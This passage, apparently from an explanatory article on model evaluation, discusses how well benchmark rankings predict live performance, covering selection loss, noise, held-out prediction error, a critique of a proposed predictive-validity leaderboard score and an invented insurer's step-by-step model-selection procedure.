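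The importance of a two-point loss also depends on how much the models differ. In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn against dividing the loss by the full range of scores, because one weak model can make any mistake look small. In Example B, the loss is 4% of the full range but 50% of the range among the five good models. Their measure starts the range at the lowest score that isn't an outlier, so it gives a loss of 50% even with the weak model included.

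Kwon and colleagues also checked whether ranking measures identify good methods for choosing a model. They compared six methods for choosing among 43 image-recognition models on 22 tasks. In pairwise comparisons, the method with the higher rank correlation picked the worse model in 43% of cases. This is not much better than chance, but the correlation covered only models in both the predicted and the true top five. A correlation across all 43 models might have been a better guide.

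Top-choice agreement can also mislead, because it counts small and large mistakes equally. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) compares methods of recommending a model from past records. On a summarization test, one method ranked first on every top-one and top-three measure but had the lowest loss in only six settings, because a few large mistakes accounted for most of the loss.

### When the best live model was lucky

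Noise makes selection loss look larger than it is, because the best live score is partly luck. Suppose the five good models in Example B are equally good and each live score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five scores would still be about 2.3 points above their average, so the measured loss of 2 points could be due to noise alone.

Luck can also inflate the leading scores on a static benchmark. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, when it had results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of problems, ranked the models on it and recorded how much the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the two leaders' shared score of 79.2%. The typical record-setting improvement in 2025 was smaller,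 at 0.8 points. They put 13 models in the leading tier, so failing to pick the exact winner on this benchmark means little.

The insurer can avoid most of this bias by using half of its live letters to find the best model and the other half to compare that model with the benchmark's leader.

### Predicting the scores of new models

Some claims are about the level of performance, such as "a model with 85 on this benchmark will get about 70% of letters right". The right test for these is prediction error on held-out models. A researcher fits a formula to some of the models, uses it to predict the live scores of the others, and averages the absolute errors.

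Example B fails this test badly despite its Pearson correlation of 0.995. A straight line fitted to the five good models predicts a live score of 82 for the weak one, which scored 10. If the benchmark's leader is left out instead, the fitted line predicts 65 for it, close to its live score of 63. But the average live score of the other four good models is also 63, so the benchmark adds nothing to that prediction.

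The choice of held-out models matters as much as the formula. Zhu predicted each benchmark from the others but held out configurations at random, so another setting of the same model could remain in the training data. Amin left out all of one company's models at a time, which tests whether a formula works for a developer absent from the training data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, split by date, as a buyer has to. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release and five known scores for the new model, with a median error of 4.83 points. Their targets were mostly other published benchmarks, so the error for the insurer's letters could be much larger.

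The age of the questions also matters. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 models on 12 sets of dated questions about subjects such as patents and finance. The score on the latest year's questions predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average score over all earlier years did. A benchmark that mixes questions from a decade may therefore predict performance on next year's letters less accurately than its most recent questions alone.

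### The proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

In the position paper *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. They define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and their ranks on new ones, and propose three kinds of new tasks for industrial maintenance:

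- In the mildest shift, the new tasks are a random part of the same benchmark.
- In a moderate shift, they come from a part of the benchmark that played no role in the ranking, such as hydraulic pumps after a ranking on chillers and other subjects. Each of six parts takes a turn as the new one.
- In the strongest shift, they are altered versions of the original tasks. The alterations reword the request, rename the equipment, change how it expresses the dates or add irrelevant information.

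This is clearly better than a single comparison, because a ranking could hold up after rewording but not on pumps. But they should not turn predictive validity into a score for each agent, because a correlation describes how the order of a whole group of agents changes between tests. It is a property of the leaderboard. A single agent has only one rank on each test, which isn't enough to compute a correlation.

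What they propose for each agent is a different quantity:

score = α × average result − β × spread of ranks − γ × spread of results

The spread of ranks is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the three kinds of new tasks. The spread of results is the interquartile range of its results on individual tasks, which is the width of the middle half. The formula rewards good average results and penalises instability, but it doesn't measure how well one result predicts another.

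It also mixes units, so which agent wins can depend on whether average results are written as fractions or percentages. Suppose the three weights are equal and each task is simply passed or failed. Agent X passes 80% of tasks and ranks first, third and fifth on the new tests. Agent Y passes 20% and ranks 20th, which is last, every time. Both have an interquartile range of zero, because more than three quarters of each agent's results are the same. The spread of ranks is 2 for X and zero for Y. If the averages are written as 0.8 and 0.2, X scores −0.4 and Y scores 0.07, so Y wins despite always ranking last. X wins easily if they are written as 80 and 20.

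Well-chosen weights would prevent this absurd result. Patel and colleagues have not fitted any yet, and they say the form of the equation isn't final. They plan to choose the weights that make the score agree best with ranks on the two stronger shifts. The spread of ranks is already calculated from those results, so they would need new tasks to show that the score predicts anything.

Patel and colleagues also list conditions the evidence must meet to support their position, and promise to publish the position as refuted if those conditions fail. The main one is a Spearman correlation below 0.85 between the original and new rankings on at least two of the three shifts. Another, which is closer to a buyer's decision, is that at least one of the original top three drops out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits.

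The 0.85 threshold is arbitrary. In normally distributed data, it means that about 83% of pairs are in the same order. Noise can also push the correlation below the threshold. If both evaluations have a reliability of 0.8, even a ranking that transfers perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.8, which would count in favor of their position. They cite the execution result from the CODS 2025 competition as partial support, although it came from 13 teams and very noisy scores. A fair test would report reliability next to the correlation.

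Patel and colleagues acknowledge most of their paper's limitations. They ran no new experiments and say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position. All of it comes from industrial maintenance, and the 14 studies they draw on are unpublished. They also have no data linking rankings to results in real factories, such as how often operators override an agent. All three shifts stay within one benchmark, so a ranking could pass every test and still not predict how well agents perform in a factory.

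### WILD: judging a test by what it predicts

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judge methods of measuring general ability by their predictive validity, meaning how well they predict models' performance on many other tasks. To compare methods, they built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks.

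Their method uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In its simple form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Krumdick and colleagues add narrower abilities to the general one and let each question draw on them to a different degree.

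Researchers used 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions and held out the other ten, repeating this with 20 random splits. For each held-out model, a program picked the question whose answer should most improve the predictions, used the answer to update its estimate of the model's abilities, and then picked the next question. After 16 questions, the program predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with a mean absolute error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points.

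Because some questions need far more text than others, Krumdick and colleagues also had the program weigh each question's value against its length. This cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

Testing predictions on 112 tasks is far more demanding than reporting a correlation with one hand-picked benchmark. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the actual accuracy on each task was measured on only 128 questions, so chance alone could account for up to about 3.5 points.

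An error of 7 points is still too large for choosing between close competitors. If the errors for two models were independent and normally distributed, the predictions would rank a model with a true 5-point lead first only about 66% of the time. The method is better suited to estimating roughly how good a new model is.

The 112 tasks were new to the held-out models, but the method had been given data on how the other 55 models answered the same questions. The insurer would therefore have to try many models on letters before it could use the method to predict another model's success with letters. Predicting across random splits is also easier than predicting later models from earlier ones, and related models could fall on both sides of a split. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, though a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no clear loss of accuracy. Most of the tasks are short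 and have one correct answer, unlike a letter to an angry customer.

### A procedure for the insurer

The following invented case puts these checks together.

1. Name the decision and the reference. The insurer wants one model to draft 100,000 letters over the next six months. The reference is the percentage of drafts that its staff would send unchanged, without knowing which model wrote them.
2. State the expected result. Before testing, the insurer writes down that it will trust the benchmark's leader if the Spearman correlation is at least 0.6 and the selection loss is at most 3 points. Each point means 1,000 more letters to rewrite.
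3. Choose current models. It takes ten models that it could actually buy, all released in the past six months.
4. Repeat both evaluations. It runs the benchmark twice with different questions, and has every model answer 400 real claims in each of two separate months.

| Model | Release month | Benchmark | Letters, first round | Letters, second round | Letters, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5 | 88 | 71 | 69 | 70 |
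| C2 | 6 | 87 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| C3 | 4 | 85 | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| C4 | 6 | 84 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| C5 | 2 | 82 | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| C6 | 4 | 80 | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| C7 | 3 | 78 | 70 | 68 | 69 |
| C8 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| C9 | 3 | 73 | 65 | 63 | 64 |
| C10 | 1 | 70 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The benchmark column is the average of the two runs, which correlate at 0.95. The two rounds of letters correlate at 0.89. With scores this reliable, noise would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96.

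5. Plot the models. The points rise fairly steadily and none is far from the rest. But the four best models on the benchmark are in a very different order on letters, with only two of their six pairs the same way round.
6. Report both correlations with intervals. Pearson's is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.98, and Spearman's is 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.98.
7. Adjust for release date. Even within six months, newer models do better on both evaluations. Removing a straight-line effect of release month lowers Pearson's correlation to 0.69, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.93. The benchmark probably adds something to knowing which models are newest, but it isn't clear how much.
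8. Compute the loss. Pairwise accuracy is 84%, but the benchmark's leader, C1, gets 70% on letters and C2 gets 75%. Choosing C2 by either round and comparing the two models on the other also gives a loss of 5 points. The correlation meets the insurer's first condition and the loss fails the second, so it shouldn't simply buy the leader. The benchmark did find the right shortlist, since its top four are also the top four on letters. Before switching entirely to C2, the insurer could assign incoming claims to C1 and C2 at random, in line with the advice in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* to confirm such decisions with a live randomised test.
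9. Test again on later models. The insurer fixes its formula, letters = 6.9 + 0.754 × benchmark, before five new models come out. They score 90, 89, 86, 83 and 81 on the benchmark and 76, 72, 74, 70 and 65 on letters. The average prediction error is 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 for guessing 72 every time, the average of the earlier top four. This time the benchmark's leader is also the best at letters, so the loss is zero. That makes one wrong choice and one right one. Two decisions are too few to estimate top-choice agreement, however many models each one involved, so the insurer should keep the same record for every new batch.
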